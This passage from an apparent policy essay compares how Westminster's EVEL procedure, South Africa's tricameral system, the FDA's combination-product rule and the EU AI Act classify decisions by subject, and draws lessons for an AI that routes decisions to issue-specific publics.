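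Certification would not have saved the measure, because the whole House still had to approve it and voted it down. The double veto protected Scottish workers even though the certification test would not have counted the effects on them.

### Five hundred certificates and no changed result

Gover and Kenny examined every use of the procedure between October 2015 and April 2017.

| | Eligible | Certified, at least in part | Share |
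|---|---|---|---|
| Government bills | 33 | 18 | 55% |
| Clauses and schedules | 1,922 | 501 | 26% |
| Ministers' rules that needed a vote | 259 | 59 | 23% |

Some experts had doubted that anyone could identify English laws reliably, but these figures suggest that the job was manageable. However, the result depended heavily on the size of the unit being classified. If the Speaker could have certified only whole bills that applied to England alone, he would have certified none.

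The certificates had no visible effect on what became law. The procedure applied to 22 votes and changed the outcome of none, and English members never used their veto. This was mainly because the Conservatives had a bigger majority in England than in the whole House, so a bill that passed the full vote was unlikely to fail the English one. The UK Government's *English Votes for English Laws Technical Review Document* (2017) concluded that early worries about certification had proved unfounded. Gover and Kenny broadly agree that the procedure worked, but stress that political conditions had hardly tested it. The hospital vote of 2003 suggests what might have happened under a government without an English majority. Ministers may also have quietly dropped plans that English members would have blocked, which would not appear in the record of votes.

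The committees gave English members little chance to speak, either. They sat for a total of 98 minutes across 15 bills, including 43 minutes on the Housing and Planning Bill. Nobody made a speech on 11 of the bills. At a hearing, the chair of a Commons committee asked why the separate stage was necessary when so much of the business was "so totally non-contentious". In 2013, an independent commission had proposed that English members state their view early in a bill's progress and that the rest of the House remain free to overrule it. This would have been weaker than a veto, but people might have noticed it more.

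The procedure stopped operating in April 2020, during the pandemic, because the Commons could not easily count English votes separately under its temporary voting system. The Bennett School (2020), a policy institute at Cambridge, reported that this affected the "rule of six", which limited gatherings in England to six people. The Speaker confirmed that the measure met the test for certification. People would dispute how to classify a limit on gatherings during an outbreak, but the classification made no difference here, because the House had set the procedure aside and English members got no veto.

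The Commons abolished EVEL in July 2021. Ministers argued that it made legislation slower and more complicated, and that all members should have an equal vote. EVEL had few defenders, since only one party had supported it and it had never changed a result. Shortly before the vote, Kenny and Gover (2021) accepted in *Deliver us from EVEL?* that the procedure had flaws, but argued that abolishing it would leave open how Parliament should represent England.

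### The list, the side effects and the official

A biased classification can come from the list of domains, the rule about side effects or the person who applies them. Comparing the two legislatures makes it possible to separate these sources of bias, because each had a different weakness.

If Bercow had classified South Africa's education bills, he would have had to give White schools to the White chamber, because the schedule listed education as an own affair. Taxes would still have been a general affair. A fair-minded official who applied the list faithfully would have produced almost the same results. Each entry was hard to object to, since letting each group run its own schools and support its own farmers sounds even-handed. The list was unfair because it separated schools from the taxes that paid for them and housing from the laws that determined where each group could live.

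At Westminster, the Speaker's list of qualifying subjects depended on the powers that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland already had. A government therefore could not easily change the list to win a particular vote, but it could still avoid certification by putting two provisions together, as the Sunday trading clause shows. An AI's designers could also take their list of issues from existing law so that it would be hard to change for a particular decision, but they would inherit any unfairness in it.

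Every list then needs a rule for ignoring some side effects. Public spending in England helps to determine the grants that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland receive. If every such effect had counted, the Speaker could have certified very little. South Africa's rule was much stricter on paper, since one group's institutions were not supposed to affect another group's interests. But money spent on White schools could not be spent on other children, so the rule, read literally, would have left almost no own affairs. The State President could keep the system working only by overlooking such effects. No court could ask which ones he had overlooked, whereas the Commons published its instruction to ignore them.

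Whether an effect counts as "minor" under that instruction depends on how it is measured. Suppose that 4,000 Scottish shop workers each lost the £1,400 that Esterson feared. The total would be £5.6 million, or about £1 for each person in Scotland. That average is minor, but the loss would be serious for each of the workers. The Speaker's order gave no guidance on which measure to use.

Small effects can also add up. Suppose an AI treats a festival as purely cultural if it expects fewer than 100 infections among people who don't attend. Twenty festivals that each cause 60 such infections would all count as cultural, and the health public would have no say over 1,200 infections. The AI could avoid this by keeping a running total and consulting the health public once the total passed a limit. But then whether a festival was scrutinised would depend on the order of applications.

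The Speaker asked mainly where a clause applied, not whom it would affect. That fits the view that people deserve a say in decisions they are subject to, but not the all-affected principle. An AI using the same approach would treat an order to cancel a festival as applying to the organisers and the worshippers, and the traders' lost income as only a "consequential" effect.

The choice of official matters most where the list and the rule leave room for judgement. For a higher education bill in 2016, the government's own advice suggested that 71 of the 125 clauses and schedules would qualify for certification. The Speaker initially certified 8. Both were applying the same test, so the gap of 63 indicates how much discretion a classifier can have. Gover and Kenny found apparent disagreements on at least ten bills, but the government accepted the Speaker's rulings and hardly anyone complained.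 One member of the Scottish National Party told them that the Commons clerks were doing a better job than the government.

The Westminster case does not show that an independent official solves the problem. Nobody lost a vote because of the Speaker's rulings, so nobody had much reason to attack them. His position was closer to that of American judges in states with lenient single-subject rules, where politics also mattered less. South Africa's State President had a stake in the results and could change who voted, so his incentives were much worse.

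A mistake also had different effects in the two systems. At Westminster, a wrongly certified clause still needed the approval of the whole House, so MPs from outside England could vote on it. In South Africa, a certificate excluded the other chambers from the decision. An issue-specific base is more like the South African system, because an AI that assigns a festival to the culture public does not consult anyone else.

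Designers could copy the double veto by letting the culture public decide on the festival and giving the whole region the power to block its decision. This would make classification errors less harmful, but it would favour the default, which stands when the two disagree. Members for England and Wales backed longer Sunday hours, but the old law stayed in force. For the festival, a disagreement would mean cancellation if holding it required both approvals, and would let it go ahead if cancelling it did.

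### Whether exclusion explains the injustice

Someone might object that the South African case is not evidence about dividing decisions into issues. The country's constitution was unjust because it denied most of the population a vote, and any method of making decisions would have been unjust under that exclusion.

Much of this is right. Suppose Black voters had had a fourth chamber, and seats in proportion to their numbers in that chamber, in the electoral college and on the President's Council. They could have chosen the State President and so controlled the classification of bills. They could also have rewritten the general laws on taxes, school funding and where people could live. White control of most public money would have ended quickly, even if the division into own and general affairs had stayed in place.

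The division would still have protected segregated schools. Moving education out of the schedule required a majority of the members of every chamber, so 90 of the 178 White members could have blocked it indefinitely. The new majority could have cut the schools' funding but could not have voted directly to desegregate them.

The treatment of Coloured and Indian voters is stronger evidence, because the constitution did include them. If all 130 of their representatives and 25 White members had supported opening White schools to every child, the proposal would have passed by 155 votes to 153 in a single chamber where all 308 members voted on every subject. As a White own affair, it would have gone only to the House of Assembly and failed by 153 to 25. Black voters are excluded in both cases, so their exclusion can't explain the difference.

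An AI that gave every resident a place in at least one public would avoid South Africa's worst injustice. It could still leave some residents, like those 130 members, with a vote on many things but not on the one that shut them out. Voluntary membership, as in Cole's plan, would reduce this danger. South Africans had no such choice, because the law assigned them to their groups.

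## The American priority rule for products that are both drug and device

A priority rule can leave a classifier less discretion than South Africa's State President or the Speaker of the Commons had, because it fixes in advance which domain takes a decision that falls into several. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used such a rule since 1990 for products that combine a medicine with a piece of equipment. Separate FDA centres review medicines and equipment before they go on sale. Under the rule, one centre takes the lead on the whole product, which is simpler than having several groups decide in turn.

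### Sorting the parts of a product

American law defines a drug as an article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease or to affect the body's structure or functions. A device is an instrument, implant or similar article with the same kinds of purpose, but it must not achieve its "primary intended purposes" through chemical action in or on the body or by being metabolised. Biological products include vaccines, blood components and viruses. A combination product contains parts from at least two of these categories. The parts may form one object, come in one package or be labelled for use together.

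The categories overlap because every device also meets the definition of a drug, as the FDA explained in the Federal Register (2005), the government's official journal. The FDA therefore checks each part of a product in a fixed order. A biological part counts as biological, even if it also meets another definition. A part that isn't biological but meets the definition of a device counts as a device, and anything left over counts as a drug. Each part gets exactly one label, which the FDA calls its mode of action.

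The FDA must then find the "primary mode of action" of the whole product and assign it to the matching centre. Congress introduced this test in 1990 without defining it. In 2005 the FDA defined it as the mode of action that should do most to produce the benefits the whole product is meant to have for the patient, and set out what to do when nobody can tell which that is:

1. If the FDA can identify the most important therapeutic action with reasonable certainty, that action determines the centre.
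2. If it can't, the product goes to the centre that regulates other combination products raising similar questions of safety and effectiveness.
3. If there are no such products, it goes to the centre with the most expertise on the most significant of those questions.

"Reasonable certainty" means that knowledgeable experts are not in doubt, given the data available at the time. In June 2026, the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code, still had the 2005 version of the regulation, *Designated agency component* (1991).

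### A stent and a contact lens

A stent is a small tube that holds an artery open. Some stents also release a drug that stops new tissue from growing and blocking the artery again. The FDA reasons that the tube provides the main treatment and the drug makes it safer or more effective, so the device centre takes the lead at the first step of the rule and no later step is needed.

A contact lens that releases a drug for glaucoma, an eye disease, goes through all three steps. The lens corrects vision and the drug treats the disease, and neither action serves the other. The FDA doesn't rank the two, even though treating glaucoma might seem more important than replacing a pair of glasses, so the first step doesn't settle the matter. The second doesn't either, because in the FDA's example nobody has yet submitted a similar combination. The third step gives the lead to the drug centre, because the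 hardest questions concern the drug's composition, manufacture and performance in patients, while the lens is fairly routine.

Expertise can also favour the device centre. The Federal Register gives the example of an implant that stabilises a fractured spine and slowly releases a painkiller. Again, neither action is clearly secondary, but the hardest questions are about the implant's strength and wear, so it goes to the device centre.

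If another company later submits an identical contact lens, the second step assigns it to the drug centre because the first lens went there. This gives companies some certainty, but a close call about one product can determine which centre reviews similar products later.

### What the lead centre decides

The lead centre has primary responsibility for reviewing the product before sale and regulating it afterwards. It can consult the other centres, and the FDA can require a separate application for each part. For the spinal implant, the device centre would consult the drug centre about the painkiller. The FDA says that the primary mode of action determines only which centre leads, and that the agency decides separately which legal requirements apply. It may assign the same product to different centres for different uses.

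Classification as a drug rather than a device can be expensive for a product's maker. Genus, which makes a barium liquid for patients to swallow before an X-ray, estimated that clearance as a device would cost about $60,000. Henderson (2021) reports in *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* that the company expected approval as a drug to cost more than $500,000, plus at least $186,000 a year to stay on the market.

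A company unsure of its product's category can ask the FDA for a binding decision and must recommend an answer. If the FDA doesn't reply within 60 days, the recommendation becomes final. The deadline prevents endless delay, but an AI that copied this rule would favour whoever applied. Festival organisers, for example, would recommend the culture public, and their choice would stand if the classifier missed the deadline.

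### Five years over a skin wash

The French company Prevor makes a spray for workers who have splashed acid or another corrosive chemical on their skin. The spray comes in a pressurised canister and is about 96 percent water and 4 percent a compound called diphoterine. In August 2009 Prevor asked the FDA to confirm that the spray was a device. The company said that washing the chemical away accounted for about 90 percent of the effect and neutralising it for about 10 percent.

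Everyone agreed that the canister was a device, so the argument was about the liquid. The FDA classified it as a drug three times, for different reasons.

| FDA decision | Main purpose of the liquid | When chemical action makes it a drug |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, upheld in 2011 | To wash chemicals off the skin and to neutralise them | When a main purpose depends on it "even in part" |
| 2013 | To help prevent and minimise burns | When it "meaningfully contributes" to that purpose |
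| 2015 | To help prevent and minimise burns | When it achieves that purpose |

Prevor objected that the FDA had invented the words "even in part". It also noted that the FDA regulated a similar product, a lotion with a sponge for removing toxic chemicals, as a device. The FDA replied that the sponge scrubbed the skin, whereas Prevor's canister only delivered the liquid. In *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2012), Judge Collyer found this distinction flimsy, since the force of the spray also helps to remove chemicals. She set the decision aside because the FDA had stretched the law and had not explained why neutralising chemicals was a primary purpose.

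The FDA's next decision replaced the two purposes with a single broader one. Prevor's supporters complained that almost any product has only one purpose if the description is general enough. American courts have the same difficulty with the word "subject". In *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2014), Collyer accepted the broader purpose because Prevor had used it in its own application. But she set the decision aside again because contributing to a result is not the same as achieving it. She refused to declare the spray a device herself and left the scientific questions to the FDA.

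In January 2015 the FDA (2015) applied the word "achieve" and reached the same result. Its evidence was good. In Prevor's own experiment, 68 millilitres of the liquid brought a beaker of strong alkali close to neutral, while it took 149 millilitres of water to do the same. A portable emergency shower has to deliver 20 gallons a minute for 15 minutes, or 300 gallons, while Prevor's largest canister held little more than one gallon. If so little liquid can prevent a burn, washing alone is unlikely to be the reason. But the beaker experiment couldn't measure how well a spray washes skin, so it didn't establish what share of the effect was chemical.

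The FDA also said that the 90 percent figure was irrelevant because it finds the primary mode of action by comparing a product's parts, here the liquid and the canister. Once the FDA counted the liquid as a drug, it attributed both the washing and the neutralising to the liquid, and only the delivery to the canister. If it had compared washing with neutralising and believed Prevor's figures, the product would clearly have gone to the device centre. The choice of what to compare therefore largely settled the answer before anyone applied the priority rule.

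This also helps to explain why the skin wash is a drug when a drug-coated stent is a device, a question a lawyer raised on the blog Health Law Advisor (*Posts tagged Prevor*). The device part of the stent holds the artery open, which is most of what the patient needs, whereas the device part of the skin wash is only its can.

More than five years after Prevor's request, the FDA was still deciding which centre should lead and had not begun to review whether the spray worked. An AI deciding about a festival next week would not have time for such a long dispute over which domain should lead.

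### Limits on choosing the label

Congress changed the law after the Prevor rulings. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, the FDA may not treat a combination product as acting primarily as a drug solely because it has some chemical action in or on the body. This might not have helped Prevor, since the FDA had argued in 2015 that the liquid worked by chemical action. *FDA Finalizes Combination Product Classification Guidance* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the FDA also issued final guidance on classification in 2017 to replace two drafts from 2011, one of which had contained the "even in part" test.

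The Genus case then limited the FDA's discretion over products with a single part. The FDA accepted that the company's barium liquid appeared to meet the definition of a device, because it shows up on X-rays without any chemical action. But some similar liquids act chemically, and the FDA wanted to regulate them all as drugs for consistency. It argued that it could choose which category to apply when a product met both definitions.

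Henderson, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected the FDA's argument because every device also meets the definition of a drug, so the argument would have let the FDA treat any device as a drug. The court held that the narrower definition had to prevail. It would not let similarity between products override a definition that Congress had written, although the FDA's wish for consistency was reasonable and the second step of the agency's own rule for combination products is based on similarity. A few months later, the FDA announced that it might have to regulate some approved drugs as devices, according to *After court defeat, FDA shifts to regulating some drugs as devices* (Craven, 2021).

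The FDA lost in the second Prevor ruling and the Genus ruling even though the judges applied a doctrine that required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so the FDA now has even less freedom to interpret the categories.

### Why the rule usually works

The disputes over the skin wash and the barium liquid were about definitions, while the rule for choosing a lead centre was much less controversial. Nearly all of the 17 groups and companies that commented on the FDA's proposal supported it at least in part. When the FDA checked the vast majority of its earlier assignments against the new definition, it found they would have stayed the same. This suggests the rule described a practice that already worked, so its success is weaker evidence that it would work somewhere new.

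The rule works partly because its list of categories is closed. When a commenter asked the FDA to update the definitions for new technology, the agency answered that only Congress could change them. The definition of a drug is also broad enough to cover parts that don't fit elsewhere. An AI's designers could copy this by writing a fixed list of publics and naming one to take whatever is left over. The list would become outdated, as Cole expected of any list of functions, but it would at least provide an answer.

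The rule also always produces a decision, because some centre must have the most expertise, and if the FDA takes too long, it must follow the company's recommendation. Precedents make the result easier to predict if people can see them. The FDA publishes some of its decisions, including the one on the skin wash, which appears in *Redacted Decision Letters* with confidential details removed.

But any set of publics could have a final tie-breaker, such as a coin toss. The losing centre can accept the FDA's tie-breaker because all the centres share the aim of giving patients safe and effective treatment. If the device centre led on the glaucoma lens, its reviewers would still want to know whether the drug worked, and they could ask the drug centre. A wrong assignment might waste money or cause reviewers to miss a problem, but the reviewers would still care about treating the patient's glaucoma.

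The shared aim also gives experts something to measure. In another of the FDA's examples, an implant blocks the blood supply to a tumour and also releases a cancer drug. Researchers can compare the two effects because both are meant to treat the same tumour. The device centre leads because blocking the blood supply alone has been shown to work much better than the drug alone. Even within medicine, such a comparison can easily become impossible. The two parts of the contact lens treat different problems, so the FDA instead considers which part raises harder questions.

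### A festival has no primary effect

An AI that applied the same rule to the festival during an outbreak would look for the effect that contributes most to the festival's overall intended purpose. The organisers intend to worship, so the culture public would take the lead. Infections and traders' earnings would count only as side effects, however large they were.

If the AI instead classified an order to cancel the festival, its intended purpose would be to prevent disease, and the health public would lead. Holding the festival and cancelling it are two answers to the same question, yet the rule would assign them to different publics. A test of predominant purpose, such as the one European courts use for laws, has the same weakness when the two sides want different things. The economy public might never lead, because neither holding nor cancelling the festival is mainly meant to affect trade.

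The FDA can focus on intended effects when it picks a centre because that centre will examine the side effects later. A drug reviewer who approves a dangerous drug has failed at the job, but a culture public that accepts some infections for the sake of the festival may be doing what its members want on reflection.

The AI could look for a broader purpose that all the publics share, such as the region's well-being, much as the FDA replaced washing and neutralising with preventing burns. Experiments can show which action prevents more burns, but they cannot show how many people missing a festival would be as bad as one infection. Suppose the festival matters to 20,000 worshippers and would cause 50 infections. If one infection is as bad as 300 people missing the festival, the 50 infections are as bad as 15,000 people missing it, and the cultural effect is primary. If one infection is as bad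 as 500 people missing it, the total is 25,000 and the health effect is primary. The AI would therefore need to know how to weigh health against worship before it could decide whose weighing should count.

The fallbacks don't solve this. Under the second step, the culture public would point to earlier festivals and the health public to markets that closed in earlier outbreaks. Both precedents are similar in some respects, so choosing between them would repeat the original dispute. Under the third step, the AI would pick the public with the most expertise on the most significant question, but someone would first have to decide whether the risk of infection or the loss of the rite is more significant. This step also treats a public as a panel of experts, although its members are there because their values count.

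An AI could still use the FDA's rule where publics want the same thing and differ mainly in what they know. If everyone wants the festival hall to have clean air at a given cost, the health public can sensibly lead on choosing the ventilation and consult the others. The rule is less suited to deciding how many pilgrims to allow in the hall, because a better estimate of infections wouldn't settle how many infections the worshippers and the health public should accept.

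## The European Union's AI Act as a law with several subjects

The FDA's rule always puts one centre in the lead, even when a product does two important things. In the European Union, a law with two equally important purposes can be classified under both. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, so every EU law must rest on at least one treaty article, known as its legal basis. The European Commission usually proposes the law, and the legal basis determines how much say the elected European Parliament has, whether the Council of national ministers must be unanimous, and sometimes which countries the law binds. A dispute about a law's subject can therefore affect who is able to block it.

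The EU's Court of Justice settles these arguments by looking for what lawyers call the law's centre of gravity:

1. If a law has one main purpose and its other purposes are incidental, it rests on the article for the main purpose.
2. If it has several inseparable purposes of equal rank, it rests on all the matching articles.
3. If those articles have incompatible procedures, the Court chooses one of them anyway.

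### Two laws on waste

Factories that make titanium dioxide, a white pigment, produce polluting waste. In June 1989 the Council adopted a directive that banned some of this waste and limited the rest. Its first article gave two aims, reducing pollution and improving competition in the industry. Both were plausible, because a factory in a country with strict rules pays more to treat its waste than a rival elsewhere.

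The Commission had proposed the directive under the treaty's article on the internal market. Under it, the Council could act by qualified majority, a weighted majority of governments, if it accepted the Parliament's amendments and the Commission had backed them. The Council needed unanimity to override a rejection by the Parliament. The Council instead used the environment article, which always required unanimity but only let the Parliament give an opinion. The ministers were unanimous, so no country lost a vote because of the choice, but the Parliament lost influence. The Commission sued, with the Parliament's support.

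Both sides appealed to the centre of gravity. The Commission located it in competition and the Council in the environment. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Commission/Council, Case C-300/89* (1991), usually known as Titanium Dioxide, the judges found that the directive concerned both, "indissociably". That would normally have called for both articles. But a combined procedure would have required unanimity every time, and ministers would have had less reason to accept the Parliament's amendments if doing so no longer made a law easier to pass. The Court therefore had to choose, and it gave three reasons for choosing the market article:

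- The treaty required all EU policies to take account of the environment, so an environmental aim did not by itself make a law environmental.
- Different national rules on waste could distort competition.
- The market article required the Commission to aim for a high level of environmental protection, so legislators could pursue that aim under it.

The Court annulled the directive. A replacement under the market article appeared at the end of 1992, three and a half years after the original, according to the European environmental policy institute IEEP (2022).

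On the day it won, the Commission began a similar case against a broader waste directive. It argued that this directive also affected the market, because it gave all member states one definition of waste and reduced the cost advantage of industries in countries with weak rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the Commission in *Commission of the European Communities v Council of the European Communities* (1993).

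| | Titanium dioxide directive | General waste directive |
|---|---|---|
| Waste covered | One industry's | All industrial and household waste |
| Main rules | Common bans and limits | Permits, disposal near the source, national plans that could block shipments |
| Effects on the market | As central as the environmental aim | Incidental |
| Correct article | Market | Environment |

The distinction is reasonable, since a law meant to open up trade in waste would hardly let countries block shipments. But the Court looked at what each law was for, so an "incidental" effect could still be large. The general directive, which covered every industry, may well have changed more companies' costs than the directive on a single pigment.

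The Court insists on "objective factors" that judges can review, such as a law's aim and content, so the Council can't settle the matter by stating its own conviction. But the legislators know the test, and they write the text in which the Court looks for the aim. The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation, for example, rests on both the market article and a public health article. Its preamble uses almost the wording of the test, describing the two aims as inseparable, with neither secondary to the other.

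### The AI Act's two legal bases

The AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems that companies sell or people use in the EU. Its preamble, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, cites Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 16 covers personal data protection, and Article 114 is the current version of the market article from the waste cases. Both articles require the Parliament's agreement and a qualified majority in the Council to pass a law, so the conflict in Titanium Dioxide did not arise.

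Nearly all of the Act rests on Article 114. Article 16 supports only some restrictions on how the police and criminal justice authorities use AI:

- the ban, with exceptions, on identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other physical traits
- the ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- the ban on inferring such things as religion or political opinions from physical traits
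- the need for authorisation to identify suspects in recorded footage.

Ireland and Denmark have long-standing exemptions from EU policy on policing and criminal justice, so whether a rule binds them can depend on which treaty article it is based on. The European Commission's *Recital 40*, a numbered paragraph of the Act's preamble, exempts Ireland from these restrictions where it has stayed out of the EU's underlying rules on police or judicial cooperation. *Recital 41* exempts Denmark without that condition.

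A single sentence of the Act can fall partly under one article and partly under the other. The Act bans an Irish employer from using AI to infer a worker's religion from a photograph, but the same ban might not bind the Irish police. For crime prediction, the exemptions cover only the use of a system. Selling one is still banned in both countries, so their police would struggle to buy a system even if the law let them use it.

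The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus. Its only legal basis is Article 114. In its proposal, the European Commission called this "in line with the original legal basis", although the original Act had two legal bases. A briefing by the European Parliament (2026) also mentions only Article 114.

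The choice has a good defence, because the omnibus leaves the special restrictions on the police unchanged. But the omnibus also lets more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in AI. The Act had allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The omnibus extends it to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI, where it is strictly necessary. Pingen (2026) reports in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* that the EU's data protection bodies supported simpler rules but were concerned about this extension. A rule on when companies may process sensitive data seems to belong under Article 16, unless data protection is incidental to regulating the market. The choice of article made little practical difference, since the same institutions would have voted under the same procedure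 either way.

### Protecting rights through market law

The European Commission's *Recital 176* lists the Act's aims, which include a better internal market, wider use of trustworthy AI, innovation, and a high level of protection for health, safety, democracy, the environment and fundamental rights. Branka Marusvić, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the role of Article 114 in such laws has changed from helping to create a common market to helping to build a regulated market that embeds public interests such as fundamental rights. Marusvić also asks how strong a basis the article provides for regulation that reaches beyond the economy.

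Market law is an awkward basis for protecting people because the EU's power to make it depends on obstacles to trade. The EU may regulate a program that screens job applicants because 27 different sets of national rules would hamper the companies that sell it. Unfairness to applicants is a reason to make the common rule strict, but it doesn't give the EU the power to make that rule. The waste judgment also rules out using Article 114 merely because a law affects the market.

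Titanium Dioxide is only a partial precedent for the AI Act. The Court relied on the market article's own requirement of a high level of environmental protection. Article 114, the current market article, requires a high level of protection for health, safety, the environment and consumers, but it doesn't mention fundamental rights.

Because the Act takes a market approach, most of its duties fall on providers, who show that they comply much as a manufacturer shows that a toaster is safe, often by following technical standards. Those standards were late, so the omnibus postponed the rules for AI in areas such as hiring and policing by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. Job applicants will therefore wait longer for protection against biased programs. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen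 Problem* and argues that they mostly bought time.

Legislators had no obviously better treaty article on which to base the Act. The article on discrimination requires a unanimous vote in the Council, so a single government could have blocked a law based on it. The EU must also respect its Charter of Fundamental Rights whichever article it uses. A law designed around people's rights might have protected them better than market law did, but it might never have passed.

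### How the Act divides up AI

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many tasks.

| Category | What puts AI in it | When the main rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Doing something on a list, such as manipulating people in harmful ways | Since February 2025, with bans on AI for sexual abuse imagery and non-consensual intimate images since 2 December 2026 |
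| High-risk areas (Annex III) | Use in one of eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | Being a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check under a listed product law | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Being able to perform a wide range of tasks | Since August 2025 |

Only the two annexes divide AI by subject. A general-purpose model could be used in health, culture and the economy, and the Act doesn't assign it to any of them. The Commission's AI Office supervises all such models, and providers of the most capable ones have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model is in that group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The amount of computation is easier to check than a model's subject, but it is only a rough guide to the harm the model can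 do.

When a company builds a product from its own AI model, the AI Office usually supervises both. The exceptions depend on the product's subject. National authorities still supervise the product if it is related to an Annex I product or used to run critical infrastructure, and in some cases involving courts, police, borders or banks.

The company is usually the first to classify its system. It states what the system is for, and even in a high-risk area it can conclude that the system poses no significant risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The company must then document its reasoning and register the system. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems at about the time the omnibus appeared, nearly two years after the Act came into force.

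Under the omnibus, a part of a product is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. So a company can't avoid the rules by describing a driving aid as a convenience if people could be hurt when it fails. Unlike the centre-of-gravity test, this test counts effects as well as purposes.

### One device, several authorities

Suppose a company sells software that ranks patients arriving at an emergency department by how urgently they need treatment. If the software counts as a medical device and needs an outside check, as all but the lowest-risk devices do, it is high-risk under Annex I. It is also high-risk under Annex III, which lists emergency patient triage.

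Under the omnibus, when both annexes cover a system, the company follows the procedure in the product law, in this case the medical-device regulation. A notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products, examines the software against both laws in a single assessment. Medical-device law requires evidence that the ranking works and is safe for patients. The AI Act adds requirements on training data, human oversight, accuracy and security, among other things.

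Notified bodies that already check medical devices can also check them against the AI requirements, if an authority has confirmed the bodies' independence and competence. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The European Parliament and Council created a list of codes for these approvals, with one set for products and another for technologies. The triage software would have one code as a medical device and another as AI that processes structured data, such as a table of pulse rates. It can have both because the codes describe what the checker must understand and don't determine whose values prevail.

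After the software goes on sale, several bodies may deal with it:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| National medical-device authority | Normally supervises the software under both laws |
| Equality body | Can obtain documents through that authority if the software may discriminate |
| Data protection authority | Enforces the rules on patients' personal data |
| AI Office | Supervises the general-purpose model, if the software uses one |

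Suppose the software ranks women with heart attacks too low and some of them get treatment too late. The company would report the injuries under medical-device law and any breach of fundamental rights under the AI Act. It can file both reports because they don't conflict, much as British regulators can give joint advice when a firm can satisfy all their rules.

Removing duplicate requirements is harder. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where companies can skip parts of the AI Act because a product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. Whether two rules are equivalent depends on the purpose. Suppose the software ranks 95 percent of 900 patients correctly but only 70 percent of 100 patients from a minority. Its overall accuracy is 92.5 percent, so it would pass a health test with a 90 percent threshold but might fail a test for discrimination. If the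 Commission accepted the health test as equivalent to the AI Act's rules on bias, it would be treating equality as incidental to health.

The omnibus also has no express rule on when the triage software must comply, though it specifies which procedure the company must follow. The software is both an Annex III system and an Annex I product, and the rules for Annex III systems apply eight months earlier. The earlier date seems the natural reading, since the software is high-risk under Annex III regardless of its status under Annex I. A company could reply that the omnibus can't be meant to require the medical-device procedure before the date for medical devices.

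### The fight over the lists

Annex I has two sections. For products in Section A, including medical devices, the AI Act's requirements apply directly alongside the product law. For those in Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly, and the EU writes similar requirements into each product law. Moving a law from Section A to Section B therefore moves much of the responsibility for AI risks from AI law to that industry's law. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreement over Annex I delayed the deal on the omnibus, which negotiators had hoped to reach in late April.

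The omnibus moved machinery to Section B. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. They complain that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain until the Commission adds AI requirements to machinery law.

The Commission's new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the AI Act's rules for products in Section A. Workers would therefore lose nothing if the Commission met that deadline and copied the Act's protections in full. But their protection now depends on a further decision by the Commission, whereas the protections in the AI Act were already law.

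Medical devices stayed in Section A, but the European Commission (2025) has separately proposed changing their place in Annex I. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, quotes the proposal to move them to Section B and opposes it, arguing that the Act already lets companies combine the two sets of requirements. If the move went ahead, the triage software would affect patients in the same way, but most of the protection against bias would have to come from medical-device law.

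### What a second legal basis leaves undecided

Allowing two legal bases avoids some bad choices. If a law is 55 percent about one subject and 45 percent about another, allowing only one basis means ignoring a purpose almost as important as the one chosen. With two bases, the difficult cases are those where the second purpose may be too minor to count, so a mistake usually excludes a purpose less central to the law.

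Using two legal bases works best when little depends on which one is chosen. The AI Act could rest on both Articles 16 and 114 because the Parliament and Council have the same powers under each. In Titanium Dioxide, where the articles gave those institutions different powers, the Court went back to choosing one. Under an issue-specific base, each subject has a different public, so the bases would conflict almost every time. An AI that found a festival during an outbreak to be equally about health and culture could consult both publics, but it would still need a rule for when they disagreed.

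The Court could rely partly on a democratic principle when it ruled out a joint legal basis that would have weakened the elected Parliament. But neither the health public nor the culture public has greater democratic standing than the other.

Applicants could also manipulate the judgement of what is incidental. Festival organisers could add to their application a paragraph about helping local traders, which would bring in the economy public, who might take their side. The AI could check whether the plans would actually help traders, as the Court checks a law's content, but it would then have to decide how much help was enough.

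Designers could borrow the omnibus's test for safety components instead. The health public would have a say if a decision was meant to protect health or could endanger it, even unintentionally. It would then have a say in the festival decision, but also in decisions about roads, swimming pools and school meals, unless someone set a minimum level of danger, which is itself a value judgement.

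## Weighting domains, and what changes when one is split

When the domains that a decision affects disagree, an AI could weigh them against each other. Domain-weighted aggregation does this by adding up an option's scores in all the domains, with a weight for each:

V(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x)

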